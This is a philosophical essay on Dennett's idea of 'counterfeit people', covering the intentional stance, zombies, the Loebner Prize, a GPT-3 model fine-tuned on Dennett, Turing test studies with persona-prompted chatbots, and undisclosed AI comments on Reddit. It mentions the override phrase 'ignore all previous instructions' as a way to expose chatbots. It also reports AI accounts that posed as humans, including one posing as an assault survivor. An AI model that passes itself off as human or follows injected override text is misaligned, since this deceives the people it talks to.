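A harder version of the charge uses Dennett's own attack on zombies. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no conscious experience. Some philosophers think the mere possibility of such a being shows that consciousness is something more than what a brain does. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) replied that people who claim to imagine zombies always imagine something else, because they forget what they have stipulated. If zombies behave exactly as we do, they complain of their pains, argue about consciousness, and are as likely as we are to invent words for states of mind. A creature that snatches its hand from a hot stove but never dreads the next burn is a simpler animal, not a zombie in this sense.

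Dennett had invented the "zimbo", a zombie that has beliefs about its own beliefs and other inner states. A zombie that behaved exactly like us would have to be a zimbo. He thought only a zimbo could pass a demanding Turing test, since the judge could keep asking what it had been like to answer the previous question. Zimboes would be convinced that they were conscious. Anyone who thinks zombies are possible must say that zimboes are wrong about this, even though neither they nor we could ever discover the mistake. Dennett found that ridiculous. He compared consciousness to health, which isn't a separate organ that could be removed while every part of the body kept working perfectly.

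Noetic Engines' 2023 blog post *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* argues that a counterfeit person looks very much like the zombie Dennett had said nobody could coherently imagine, except that it lacks personhood rather than consciousness while doing everything a person does. Its author gave both of Dennett's texts to Claude 2, a chatbot from the company Anthropic, and asked for comments. Claude 2 objected that Dennett was dividing real people from fake ones by their source, and that he should grant an AI that matched human behaviour whatever he had granted to zombies. The author thought some of these points were fair but found a "knee-jerk flavour" in them, and remarked that an LLM might have a motive for arguing for its own personhood.

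The blogger then wrote to Dennett and concluded from their correspondence that Dennett implicitly allowed for conscious beings that are not persons. This is the blogger's interpretation, not a quotation, but it agrees with the answer to Sommers. The category is also familiar, and on most views includes dogs and newborn babies.

A comment on Daily Nous gives a more technical version of the same defence. It seems to be by the philosopher David Wallace, since Sommers credits him with its main point, that intentionality comes in degrees. Humans have a great deal, thermostats have almost none and chatbots have a little, because treating ChatGPT as a rational agent helps for a while but "gives out pretty quickly". The commenter adds that consciousness and pain are further matters. Dennett explained them by applying his theory of content to systems inside the brain as well as to the behaviour of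 the whole person. So the intentional stance could be about equally useful for two systems even if only one was conscious. The two could not behave identically in every detail, but the stance does not depend on behaviour at that level of detail.

The remaining case is the perfect twin, which behaves exactly like a person. By the reasoning of the zombie paper, it would have whatever makes us persons, including our higher-order desires. Dennett should agree, because he included desires to reform one's ways among the many reactions that pain sets off in creatures like us, and he said that the same account would serve for zimboes. On his view, then, a perfect twin would be a person rather than a counterfeit.

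But the same reasoning supports Dennett. If a perfect twin must have higher-order desires, then something without them can't be a perfect twin, and sooner or later its behaviour will differ from a person's. This is easy to miss in the numbered argument because the second premise is about chatbots that *pass* as human, while the third is about *perfect* imitations. A machine can pass as human during a telephone call and still differ from a person in ways the call doesn't reveal.

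A reader commenting on Andy Masley's blog illustrates Dennett's worry with a gag from comedies of the 1980s and 1990s, in which a character records an answering-machine message that sounds like someone picking up the phone, and the caller chats for a moment before realising. The reader takes Dennett to be worried about more sophisticated versions of this trick, which might fool someone for ten minutes or for the length of an argument in a comment thread, but which closer inspection would expose. Sartwell recalls in Splice Today that Dennett himself repeatedly speculated, during their quarrel on Twitter, that Sartwell was a chatbot.

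So "counterfeit" does have a meaning in Dennett's theory, but only for imperfect imitations. Noetic Engines asks at which point an LLM would stop being a counterfeit and become one of the so-called zombies that Dennett regarded as really conscious. The question is a variant of David Chalmers's thought experiment in which someone replaces a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial ones, and we have to say when consciousness disappears. Dennett had never thought that such questions needed exact answers. In 1976 he wrote that any "passing grade" for being a person would be arbitrary. That is a bigger problem for a court deciding whether to send someone to prison for life than for a philosopher, which is another reason to define the offence by the pretence of being human rather than by the absence of personhood.

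### Banknotes and Chateau Plonque

The comparison with forged money raises a separate problem. A forged banknote identical to a real one would still be counterfeit, because the central bank did not issue it. Taken strictly, the comparison therefore seems to mean that an AI system is a fake person because of its origin, however closely it resembles a real one.

Dennett had already ridiculed that idea. *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* (Dennett, 1994) groups the claim that no manufactured thing could be conscious with other beliefs that make genuineness a matter of origin. Two examples are that only wine made under the direction of the proprietors of Chateau Plonque is genuine Chateau Plonque, and that only a canvas Cézanne painted is a genuine Cézanne. Dennett called the view that such facts about origin make some mysterious further difference, usually in value, "origin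 chauvinism". He wrote that a perfect imitation of Chateau Plonque is "exactly as good a wine as the real thing ...", and that the same goes for the fake Cézanne if experts really can't tell it apart.

Critics can quote this against the 2023 essay, but it is less damaging in context. Dennett thought there were perfectly respectable reasons for distinguishing things by origin, "eminently defensible in a court of law", as long as people understood them as protecting rights that arise from history. He objected to treating origin as a sign of some inner quality. This was more than a passing remark, since he repeated the passage almost word for word that September at a symposium in Kyoto, in Dennett (1994), *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*.

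He also applied the distinction to people. If someone made an atom-for-atom copy of you, it would be what he called "an artefactual counterfeit of you". The copy might not legally be you, so it might have no right to your belongings and not deserve your punishments. But it would be a conscious person "as genuine as any born of woman", and he compared denying this to racism. So in 1994 Dennett described something that was both a counterfeit and a genuine person. The copy is a counterfeit of *you*, an individual with a particular history, but not of *a person*, because it can do everything that a person can do.

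Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, takes Dennett's 2023 phrase "counterfeit people" to mean that they are not really people in the philosophical sense. To be consistent with what he wrote in 1994, Dennett has to mean that they can't do something people can do, not just that they came from a data centre. The comparison with money therefore fits forged notes badly, because a note is forged by virtue of who printed it. It fits a coin of inferior metal much better, since that coin would be bad even if it came from the king's own mint. Counterfeit people lack higher-order desires as the coin lacks gold.

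Dennett can use the comparison with wine for a defence that the comparison with banknotes does not allow. The owners of a vineyard can stop a rival from using their name on a bottle without showing that the rival's wine is worse. Similarly, a law could require an AI system to disclose that it is one even if it were as good a conversationalist or friend as a human being. The law would rest on people's interest in knowing whom they are dealing with, and would not require anyone to claim that a machine has no inner life. But this argument would justify only a rule about labels. It doesn't support a ban on making AI systems, just as a vineyard's right to its name doesn't let it stop rivals from making wine.

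### The same charge, one level up

Dennett's reply to Sommers depends on the claim that LLMs lack higher-order desires. David C. Wilson, a critic of the essays in *Brainstorms*, pointed out that Dennett could not consistently use one standard for ordinary beliefs and desires and another for beliefs and desires about them. If ascribing ordinary desires to a thing is justified whenever it helps to predict the thing, the same must be true of higher-order ones. Wilson noted that Dennett explicitly accepted this. The numbered argument therefore applies to higher-order desires too. If people can reliably predict a chatbot by supposing that it has desires about its desires, then it has them, and no hidden fact could show that they are fake.

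On one reading of "higher-order", this would be fatal, because Dennett had made such attitudes very easy to have. A bird that nests near the ground will feign a broken wing to lure a predator away. We explain the trick by saying that the bird wants the predator to believe something false, which is a desire about a belief. Dennett knew that the behaviour is instinctive and rigid, and that the bird does no such reasoning. He still concluded that anyone willing to use the intentional stance as a tool of prediction must accept the bird as "as much a second-order Intentional system as any man". A program that bluffs in a negotiation would qualify just as easily, and a scam chatbot almost certainly would too.

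The reply therefore needs something narrower, and the natural candidate is an idea that Dennett adopted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt held that a person can want a particular desire to be the one that moves him. The smoker notices that he has two conflicting desires and also sides with one of them. Dennett added that acting on such a wish means working on yourself as you would work on somebody else, by offering yourself arguments, threats and bribes. The bird doesn't try to influence its own desires in this way.

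This makes the claim about LLMs partly testable. A chatbot can easily write that it wishes it were less eager to please, but the sentence alone is poor evidence because the human writing it was trained on contains thousands like it. The sentence would be better evidence if ascribing the wish to the chatbot helped predict its later behavior, for example that it would notice it was flattering someone and stop, or look for ways to break the habit. In his answer to Sommers, Dennett in effect bets that such predictions would fail for the LLMs of 2023.

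The answer is therefore a claim about particular machines, and better ones could overturn it. Dennett's philosophy gives him no reason to resist that outcome. He opened the 1976 paper by saying that he was a person and so was the reader, who was "probably" human too, and he accused anyone offended by the "probably" of a sort of racism. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024) thinks that Dennett should have taken this line from the start and, instead of calling ChatGPT a counterfeit person, said that chatbots are real people who are not human, and that the danger is that they could easily adopt harmful ends en masse. By Dennett's standards, this description credits ChatGPT with too much, but it would be correct for a later system that had the desires in question. If that system pretended to be human on the telephone, it would be a real person and a counterfeit human being.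 Dennett has no separate word for this case in the 2023 essay, because he assumes there that whatever passes as human will also fall short of being a person.

### Lakhany's defence

Farhan Lakhany has defended Dennett on different grounds, citing embodiment and the need for fuller tests of behaviour. This defence bears on the second premise of the charge. We can use people's beliefs and desires to predict what they say, but also where they go, what they reach for, what they avoid and what they do when tired. A typed conversation samples a small part of that behaviour, so someone who has only exchanged messages with a chatbot has not shown that the intentional stance predicts the chatbot's behaviour in anything like the way it predicts a human being's.

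Dennett's theory allows for this, since he thought that people have much richer beliefs than thermostats because they have far more connections to the world. He made a similar argument about Cog, a humanoid robot he was helping a team at MIT build. In 1994 he reported that the team meant to make Cog responsible for its own welfare as far as possible, with built-in preferences and an alarm system to stop it from punching itself in the eye. He thought that thwarting those preferences would then bother Cog, at least in a crude way, and that most of the burden of proof would fall on anyone who denied it.

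Dennett even predicted that if Cog ever held what seemed to be robust conversations, its own statements could rival its monitoring equipment as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and feeling. This prediction need not conflict with his later public warnings about talking machines, because Cog's remarks would have been about a body that it had to look after, and observers could have compared what it said with what it did. When an LLM writes "I'm exhausted," observers have much less to compare the statement with.

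Dennett said in the same paper that he had long since dismissed the general objection that a computer's symbols don't refer to anything until something connects them to the world. Building a robot merely made it unnecessary to settle the matter. When the engineer Igor Aleksander asked him afterwards whether studying consciousness really required a body, Dennett gave the practical answer that real motors and sensors drift and make errors, and that software able to cope with this might be powerful for other tasks. He didn't say that a mind without a body was impossible.

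Dennett thought that a body supplies much of the behaviour that would justify a rich interpretation, but he did not require one. Lakhany's defence would therefore be weakened much more than Dennett's own if someone gave an LLM cameras, arms and a household to run. Dennett's reply to Sommers would be unaffected unless the robot also began to care which of its desires it acted on.

### Whether a thing has beliefs and whether to ban it

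Several Daily Nous readers thought the dispute over minds was irrelevant. One agreed with the critics that, on Dennett's own earlier principles, an advanced AI system is a believer if it behaves like one. But the reader wrote that whether to let AI systems pass as humans is a separate question, and that the law would also cover many cruder systems that Dennett would probably not count as true believers, which left plenty of room to hold both views on principle.

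This reply is the most robust, because it holds whatever we discover about what LLMs believe or want. We already forbid impostors who undoubtedly have minds. A man who practises surgery with a forged diploma has beliefs and desires, but they are no defence in court. The subtitle of Dennett's essay in The Atlantic also treats the wrong as something people do, since it says that companies that generate fake people are committing "an immoral act of vandalism".

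Another reader imagined someone who had studied *The Intentional Stance* telling Dennett that it was *useful* to treat counterfeit people as if they were real. If usefulness justifies the stance, how could he object? One answer in the thread was that he had applied his own criterion and found that treating them as real was not useful. A better answer was that the danger arises because it is useful to certain people that the rest of us treat counterfeits as real. When a buyer mistakes a sales program for a sympathetic person, the seller may gain a great deal and the buyer may lose as much.

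Even this answer concedes too much, because the question uses "useful" in a different sense from Dennett's. In his theory, the intentional stance is useful to the person who adopts it when it helps her predict what a thing will do. It need not be pleasant, profitable or good for society. A buyer takes the intentional stance when she reasons that the program wants to close the sale and that it knows which compliments have worked on her before, and she is safer for doing so. The seller hopes instead that she will feel liked by the program and trust it in return. That is the personal stance, and its usefulness to the seller is no evidence that the program has earned it.

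The 1976 paper contains a reason for the ban that doesn't depend on doubting that machines have minds. Dennett argued there that communication depends on the audience's reasonable trust in the speaker. Lies work only because people normally tell the truth, and if their statements were not normally trustworthy, making them would serve no purpose. Large numbers of impostors would damage this trust whether or not they had beliefs, and perhaps more if they did, since an impostor that can work out what you expect to hear is a better liar.

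One reason Dennett told Sommers that LLMs are not persons, rather than that it made no difference whether they were, may be that his proposal went beyond labels. He wanted to outlaw the creation of counterfeit people and to have devices everywhere interrupt their messages with a warning. Nobody has to consider how such measures would affect a chess computer, but if the systems were persons, the law would forbid a class of persons to exist and force any that did exist to carry a mark. A rule that machines must identify themselves is compatible with almost any view of their minds, but the rest of the proposal is defensible only if Dennett was right about the higher-order desires.

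## Passing as human: the Turing test and a model trained on Dennett's writings

Dennett defended the Turing test for decades, but in 2023 he wanted to make it a crime to build machines that pass as human. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. A judge types messages to two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each witness tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person.

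Turing meant the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett thought the move was simply scientific, because thinking, whatever it is, ought to have observable effects. He compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which settles whether the ball went through. Many readers have instead taken Turing's move for behaviourism, the view that there is nothing to a mind except behaviour.

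How much passing the Turing test proves depends on how people play the game, and Turing was vague about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* discusses his prediction that by the end of the twentieth century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. A machine could meet that standard by fooling three judges in ten.

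### The defence of 1985

In "Can Machines Think?", a 1985 essay to which he later added postscripts, Dennett argued that people underestimate the Turing test because they imagine too simple a conversation. Turing put no limit on the subjects, so a judge can ask for an explanation of a joke, then ask why someone might find it offensive, then ask for a version that nobody would mind. No programmer could write all the answers in advance, because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every exchange. Dennett thought that people underestimate the task by orders of magnitude, and that a computer would probably never pass.

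Dennett used a comic test for great cities to explain why passing the Turing test would mean so much. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat an elaborate French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of these will almost certainly offer much else, though none of them makes a city great. Dennett applied the same reasoning to conversation in what he called the quick-probe assumption, which holds that a machine able to win Turing's game could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things that the judge had no time to check.

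Dennett pointed out that a small town could cheat on the city test by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a Rembrandt. The test works because no town would bother. But a programmer may badly want to win Turing's test and could prepare fakes for a few expected topics, so the judge has to be free to ask for something the programmer did not prepare.

A thinking machine might fail the Turing test because it is a poor mimic, so failing doesn't prove that a machine can't think, and Dennett did not claim that it does. The 1985 essay also anticipates his 2023 warning about counterfeit people. People judge one another's intelligence every day through conversation, usually without probing. Dennett expected them to judge computers just as casually and to credit the machines with far more understanding than they had. He regarded this as a social problem as well as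 a philosophical one.

### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

A program can seem quite human when nobody probes it. People confided in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, even though it followed simple rules and had no knowledge of the world. In its best-known script, it played a psychotherapist and turned much of what the user typed into another question. Researchers now call the tendency to credit such programs with human qualities the ELIZA effect.

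Dennett saw the effect as chair of the Loebner Prize committee. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer, had offered $100,000 and a bronze medal for the first program to pass Turing's test. No program then had any prospect of passing an unrestricted version, so the organisers began with a restricted contest and a $2,000 award. They held the first contest on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, where, according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, academics, business people, reporters and passers-by filled two floors.

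In his 2023 memoir, *I've Been Thinking*, Dennett regretted joining the committee only after it had settled the rules, which he thought favoured the programs too much. Each conversation kept to one topic, such as Shakespeare, Burgundy wine or romantic problems. The organisers told the judges to chat as they would with a stranger in the next seat on a plane, and not to probe aggressively. Ten judges spent fifteen minutes at each of ten terminals, six run by programs and four by people. They ranked the terminals from most to least human and drew a line between those they thought were people and those they thought were programs.

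Dennett was sure that no program would fool anyone. He grew nervous on the day, so he and a member of the museum's staff made a certificate in a back room just in case, and he had to hand out three. The judges mistook a program for a person in seven of sixty possible cases, which astonished Dennett but not Weizenbaum, who was also on the committee. The Computer Museum counted slightly differently, reporting that four of the six programs fooled at least one judge and that two judges took one of the humans for a computer.

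The winner was Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It answered a question with a question, and when the judge politely tried to reply, it asked another. When it ran out of questions, it produced a stock witticism and waited. The judges never made it deal with a line of inquiry.

For the third contest, in December 1992, Dennett recruited journalists as judges and warned them that mistaking a program for a person would make embarrassing news about people who check facts for a living. Education Week's *You Be The Judge* (1993) describes the event, which the paper's editor and seven other media representatives judged. The topics were still narrow, but Dennett recalled that the computers "stood out like sore thumbs". The only mistakes were made by two journalists who assumed that nobody would hold such a contest without at least one decent program, and so declared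 the least eloquent human a computer. The organisers had also corrected some faults in the procedure, but making the judges suspicious seems to have mattered more than widening the topics would have.

Dennett then proposed that contestants first pass standard tests of understanding, much as figure skaters once had to perform compulsory "school figures" before the free programme. One test came from the AI researcher Terry Winograd. If city councillors deny a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence", "they" means the group, but if the reason is that "they feared violence", it means the councillors. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program needs some knowledge of councils and parades to get both right. Loebner refused the change, and Dennett and several others resigned. Dennett later said that serious laboratories stayed away because passing the test takes "too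 much Disney and not enough science" (quoted in Salon, 2003).

The contest ran until 2019 without attracting a serious contender. Today's chatbots would pass school figures of Winograd's kind with little difficulty, so Dennett's barrier would have kept out the hobbyists of the 1990s but not the systems he worried about thirty years later.

### Whether the two kinds of test remove the conflict

By 2019 Dennett was blaming Turing's proposal, along with ELIZA, for the habit of making machines seem human. On the question of evidence, this does not conflict with his earlier defense of the Turing test. He had defended an unrestricted test with a probing judge, and he later deplored machines that fool people who are not probing at all.

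The Turing test is still a poor goal for engineers, because even the unrestricted version requires the machine to pretend to be human. A machine that thought as well as any of us would lose if it truthfully answered "no" when the judge asked whether it was human. Some programs in the 1991 contest mistyped words on purpose and then corrected them. This trick has nothing to do with thinking, and it is the sort of human touch that Dennett condemned in 2019. School figures would have tested a program's understanding without asking it to pass as human.

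Dennett was slow to see this as a serious fault. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), a collection by Epstein, the psychologist who had organised the first contest, he still thought that Turing would be delighted with the results. He wrote that the contests had produced unexpected observations and enriched people's sense of what machines can do. He could become less cheerful later without changing his 1985 argument, because he only had to notice that the contests' goal, though harmless when hobbyists pursued it, would be dangerous once companies could reach it.

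### One real Dennett and four imitations

In 2022, with Dennett's permission, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text, so that its output becomes more like that text. Their paper, *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), asked whether people who knew Dennett's work well could tell his answers from those of the model, which was nicknamed DigiDan.

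The researchers asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will, God and the self, and he wrote sincere answers of 40 to 122 words. They then gave the model the same questions as an interview, with his name as the cue for a reply, and collected four answers to each. They did not select answers for quality, but they rejected any that were more than five words shorter than Dennett's and cut off longer ones at the first full stop after that length. They also rejected one answer for describing Dennett in the third person and another for being potentially offensive. For two of the questions that Dennett answered at greater length, they needed 16 and 22 attempts to get four answers that were long enough.

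Each judge saw a question with five answers in random order and had to pick Dennett's, so a random guess had a one in five chance of being right.

- The 25 experts, most of whom had read over a thousand pages of Dennett, got an average of 5.08 out of 10 right. The researchers had predicted at least 8.
- The 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, most of them with graduate degrees in the subject, averaged 4.81 out of 10.
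- The 98 ordinary participants came from Prolific, a company that supplies people for research. They answered only five questions each and averaged 1.20, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Most of them had never heard of Dennett, so their task was to find the answer by "the actual human philosopher".

The experts had clearly learned something from their reading, since they were right two and a half times as often as they would have been by guessing. Part of their success came from how the answers referred to other philosophers. They did best on the questions about David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model used surnames. A search of the model's answers for strings of six or more words that also occurred in the training texts found 21, nearly all of them stock phrases or book titles, so the model was not simply copying.

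The experts did worst on the question of whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett had replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on beliefs, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby". Only 5 of the 25 experts recognised this answer as his. Eleven chose a machine-generated answer which said that some existing robots probably had beliefs and mentioned the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT. Eight chose another machine-generated answer, about chess computers.

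The experts' mistake is understandable, because the machine's answer fits *True Believers* better than Dennett's does. Dennett more or less admitted this when he told the researchers afterwards that he wished he had added a sentence. He said he still insisted that the intentional stance works on chess computers, which he called very limited agents. The experts were comparing each answer with fifty years of his published work, and his answer that day matched it less closely than the machine's did.

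At other times the software did much worse. One answer on animal suffering was that you cannot treat a dog badly, and that if you treat him badly enough you can kill him. The experts gave this answer the lowest rating, tied with one that described consciousness as a great unmeasured force in the universe. Ordinary participants rated the consciousness answer fairly highly as something a real philosopher might say. A reader who does not already know an author's views may not notice when a good imitation of the author's style gets them wrong.

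Schwitzgebel and colleagues emphasise that this was not a Turing test. The judges could not ask follow-up questions, and the researchers assume that the experts would have detected the model in a proper conversation. The judges also knew that a machine had written four of the answers in every set, so they had to identify Dennett's answer rather than decide whether they were dealing with a person. The experiment therefore shows how well a machine could imitate Dennett but leaves open how well it could pass as a person. The researchers added that presenting machine-made text as a real person's words would arguably be counterfeiting, an idea they credited to an interview Dennett gave in 2022, before his essay in The Atlantic.

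### Dennett's reaction

Dennett found the results surprising "at least at first glance". In his memoir, he wrote that he was relieved that people with more philosophical training did better. He approved of nearly all the machine answers that had fooled the experts, though he did not wish he had said any of them himself. He was careful to call DigiDan a "which" and not a "who". He wrote that it did not understand anything and that anyone who knew what they were doing could easily unmask it.

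Dennett was more interested in what he might learn from the model about human speech. He had long argued that no inner boss decides what we say, and that many candidate phrases compete to be spoken, but he had only been able to sketch how this could work. The model was an example of something that generates well-formed candidates without understanding them. If one process picked out the promising ones, and another altered them and passed them on for further selection, perhaps a series of such steps could turn competence without comprehension into something like comprehension. He also imagined using a better version of the model to suggest ways to phrase his ideas.

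In June 2023, a month after his essay on counterfeit people, Dennett added a postscript. Language models had developed so fast that he could hardly keep up, and his friend Douglas Hofstadter had urged him to moderate some of his claims. He conceded that people could no longer easily unmask DigiDan's successors and that the model "sorta understands". Both concessions affect his defence of the Turing test, which relied on expert questioning to detect understanding and so separate the fakes from the thinkers.

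The GPT-3 model is now far out of date. The researchers fine-tuned it in March 2022, and it could process only about 1,500 words at once. The experts' scores therefore don't show how well they would do against a current system, which would probably be harder to detect.

### GPT-4.5 against human strangers

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-way game that Turing described. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, and randomly assigned each to be an interrogator or a human witness. The interrogator chatted on any subject for up to five minutes, with a person on one side of a split screen and a machine on the other, then decided which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

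The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA. All three language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang, never ended a sentence with a full stop, mostly wrote fewer than five words and did not know very much. The software delayed each reply by about as long as a person would take to read, think and type. The figures below are the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

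| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

If interrogators could not tell the witnesses apart, each machine would be judged human in about half its games. ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were trying, and it lost often enough to show that they were. LLaMa with the persona was judged human about as often as the real humans were. GPT-4.5 with the persona was judged human far more often than they were, even when the interrogators were undergraduates talking to fellow students.

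A perfect imitation of a person would win half the time, but GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of the time. Interrogators must have noticed some difference between it and the human witnesses, and taken that difference as a sign that the machine was the human. The persona matched their idea of a stranger on the internet better than the actual strangers did. Dennett's argument about zombies therefore doesn't apply to this machine.

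ELIZA's score is also evidence against Turing's benchmark. Among the Prolific participants, interrogators caught the 1960s program only 73 per cent of the time, which put it within three percentage points of the performance Turing had predicted for the end of the century. Some interrogators were no doubt careless, but many judged ELIZA human because they expected a modern AI system to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA seemed too rude or sarcastic to be one. In one game the real human was so unpleasant that the interrogator chose ELIZA, explaining "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile".

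Most interrogators also did not probe as Dennett's defence requires. They made small talk about the witnesses' day or jobs in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see what would happen, or used a standard trick for making a chatbot abandon its instructions, but few did either. A typical game ran to eight messages, and the machine's messages were very short because of its persona, so the interrogators had little text to judge. The topics were unrestricted, but in most other respects the conversations resembled those of the 1991 Loebner contest.

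Jones and Bergen consider whether the machines passed through superficial tricks of style. They answer that tricks might stop a machine from giving itself away, but it also had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This reply is fair if the charge is that the interrogators were incompetent, but weaker against Dennett, whose quick-probe assumption depends on questions that only an intelligent witness could answer. A machine with a persona that knows little and writes little has an excuse not to answer them.

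They also dismiss the objection that whoever wrote the persona deserves the credit for passing. They argue that ELIZA's programmers deserve the credit for its successes in the same way, and that a developer could train a model to behave like this without being told. They are right if the aim is to measure what a system can do. But the author of the persona matters a great deal for Dennett's proposed law, because writing a page of instructions is a deliberate act that a court could examine. Almost anyone could write such a page, which supports his 2023 claim that anybody can now make counterfeit people.

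Jones and Bergen, whose paper has a section named after Dennett's phrase, found that interrogators who knew a lot about language models or used chatbots every day were not consistently better at spotting the machine. To help people protect themselves, they suggest teaching the tactics that worked, much as Dennett's inverted Turing test would have trained operators. But one of those tactics was telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions, and people are unlikely to start a conversation with a relative that way.

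### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Interrogators in an experiment know that one of the witnesses is a machine, but people online may not know they are talking to one. In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, announced that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there for months without telling anyone. One account posed as a survivor of sexual assault, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers reported in a draft that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments usually did.

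The project did not ask readers to decide who was human, so it yields no pass rate to compare with Jones and Bergen's. It does show the situation Dennett worried about, in which people do not know they are taking part in a test. Readers of the forum can assess an argument without knowing who wrote it, but when a comment begins with the writer's own experience, they are relying on testimony, and here nobody had lived through what was described. Anyone who changed their mind because of that testimony was cheated, even if the conclusion was true.

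### A thinker or a deceived judge

In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current LLMs pass it, and current LLMs do not think. Much of the difficulty comes from using the name "Turing test" for two different tests. If it means five minutes of small talk, Jones and Bergen's 2025 results support the second claim, but ELIZA's performance is a good reason to doubt the first. If it means the unrestricted interrogation that Dennett defended, the first claim is much more plausible, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators did not conduct one. Under either meaning, their results do not prove that LLMs think or that they don't.

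A machine that passes the Turing test has always deceived the judge about which witness was human. The judge may still be right to think the machine is intelligent, but passing the test shows this only if the questions demanded enough intelligence.

Rapaport concludes that passing is irrelevant to the social and moral problems of taking a machine's output at face value. He is right that those problems arise whether or not the machine thinks, but for Dennett's purposes the ability to pass is itself part of the problem. A program that can only make small talk will fool inattentive people, while one that can survive hours of expert questioning could fool almost anybody. By Dennett's 1985 argument, the second program would also be a thinker, so the most dangerous counterfeit people would be the machines with the best claim to have minds.

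## What beliefs and desires the stance grants to present chatbots

A chatbot has beliefs, by Dennett's test, if ascribing them to it helps people predict what it will do. Suppose a woman types that her knee has been sore since she went running and asks what she can take for it. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, tells her to take it with food, and adds that it cares about her and wants her to feel better.

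### One recommendation, one ascription at a time

If we credit the chatbot with believing that ibuprofen relieves pain but can irritate the stomach and make bleeding more likely, we can predict much of what it will write next. If the woman mentions that she once had a stomach ulcer, it will withdraw the recommendation and probably suggest paracetamol. If she asks whether her father, who takes warfarin to thin his blood, can have one of her tablets, it will warn her about bleeding. From the design stance, we can predict only that the chatbot will produce a suitable reply. To work out which reply is suitable, we have to use the medical facts and assume that the chatbot has them too.

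Attributing these beliefs to the model also lets us predict what it will say in other conversations. Another user who asks it about ibuprofen and ulcers will very likely get the same warning, because the model learned about ibuprofen in training.

The belief that this woman has a sore knee, by contrast, predicts only what the chatbot writes in this conversation. Keith Frankish, a philosopher who defends Dennett's approach, explains why in *What are large language models doing?* (2024). The model does not change as people talk to it. The software stores the conversation and sends it back to the model, up to a limit, with each new message. If the woman opens a new chat in a product without a memory feature, the chatbot won't ask about her knee. Frankish notes that this makes it unclear what the believer is. It could be the copy of the model running on a server, or something that exists only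 for one session. The predictions suggest that the medical beliefs belong to the model and the belief about the knee to the session.

Attributing beliefs to a chatbot doesn't let us predict what it will do unless we also attribute desires to it. If we assume that it wants to give a reply that suits the question, we can predict that it will answer, stay on the subject and keep its reply short if the user asks for that.

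It is much harder to find behavior that the chatbot's caring about her would help predict. Someone who cared would wonder the next day how her knee was, but the chatbot does nothing of the kind once she closes the window. The company could program it to send a follow-up message, but then the schedule would be enough to predict the message. During the conversation, the assumption that it cares predicts more kind words, but so does the simpler assumption that it will keep to the tone it has adopted.

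A better test would be for her to say that she has an ulcer, knows the risk, and just wants to hear that one tablet will be fine. A chatbot concerned for her health would refuse to reassure her, while one that wanted to keep the conversation pleasant would give in. Products may well differ. If a chatbot held firm under many kinds of pressure, we would have reason to credit it with a goal of protecting users' health, but not with any attachment to her, since it would treat every user the same way.

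Some ascriptions have no predictive value. A user who supposes that a chatbot felt a pang of sympathy when it read her message will be no better at predicting what it writes or does.

Now suppose that the chatbot can search the web, read her pharmacy account and place orders, and that she asks it to get her something for the knee by Friday. We can now predict from its belief about ulcers that it will leave ibuprofen out of the basket if it finds an ulcer in her records. Crediting it with a desire to have the order arrive by Friday lets us predict that it will try a second pharmacy if the first is out of stock. It could do this in a great many ways, and we can predict the result without knowing which it will use. Dennett made the same point about the stockbroker whose order could take indefinitely many physical forms.

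### Whether talk of belief is only shorthand

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, would regard much of this as a convenient way of talking. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he points out that people say their phone thinks it is in the car park, or that the mail server won't talk to the network. This is harmless because nobody tells the mail server to try harder. He allows the same shorthand for LLMs but thinks people easily forget that it is shorthand, partly because an LLM solves reasoning problems better if you tell it to "think step by step".

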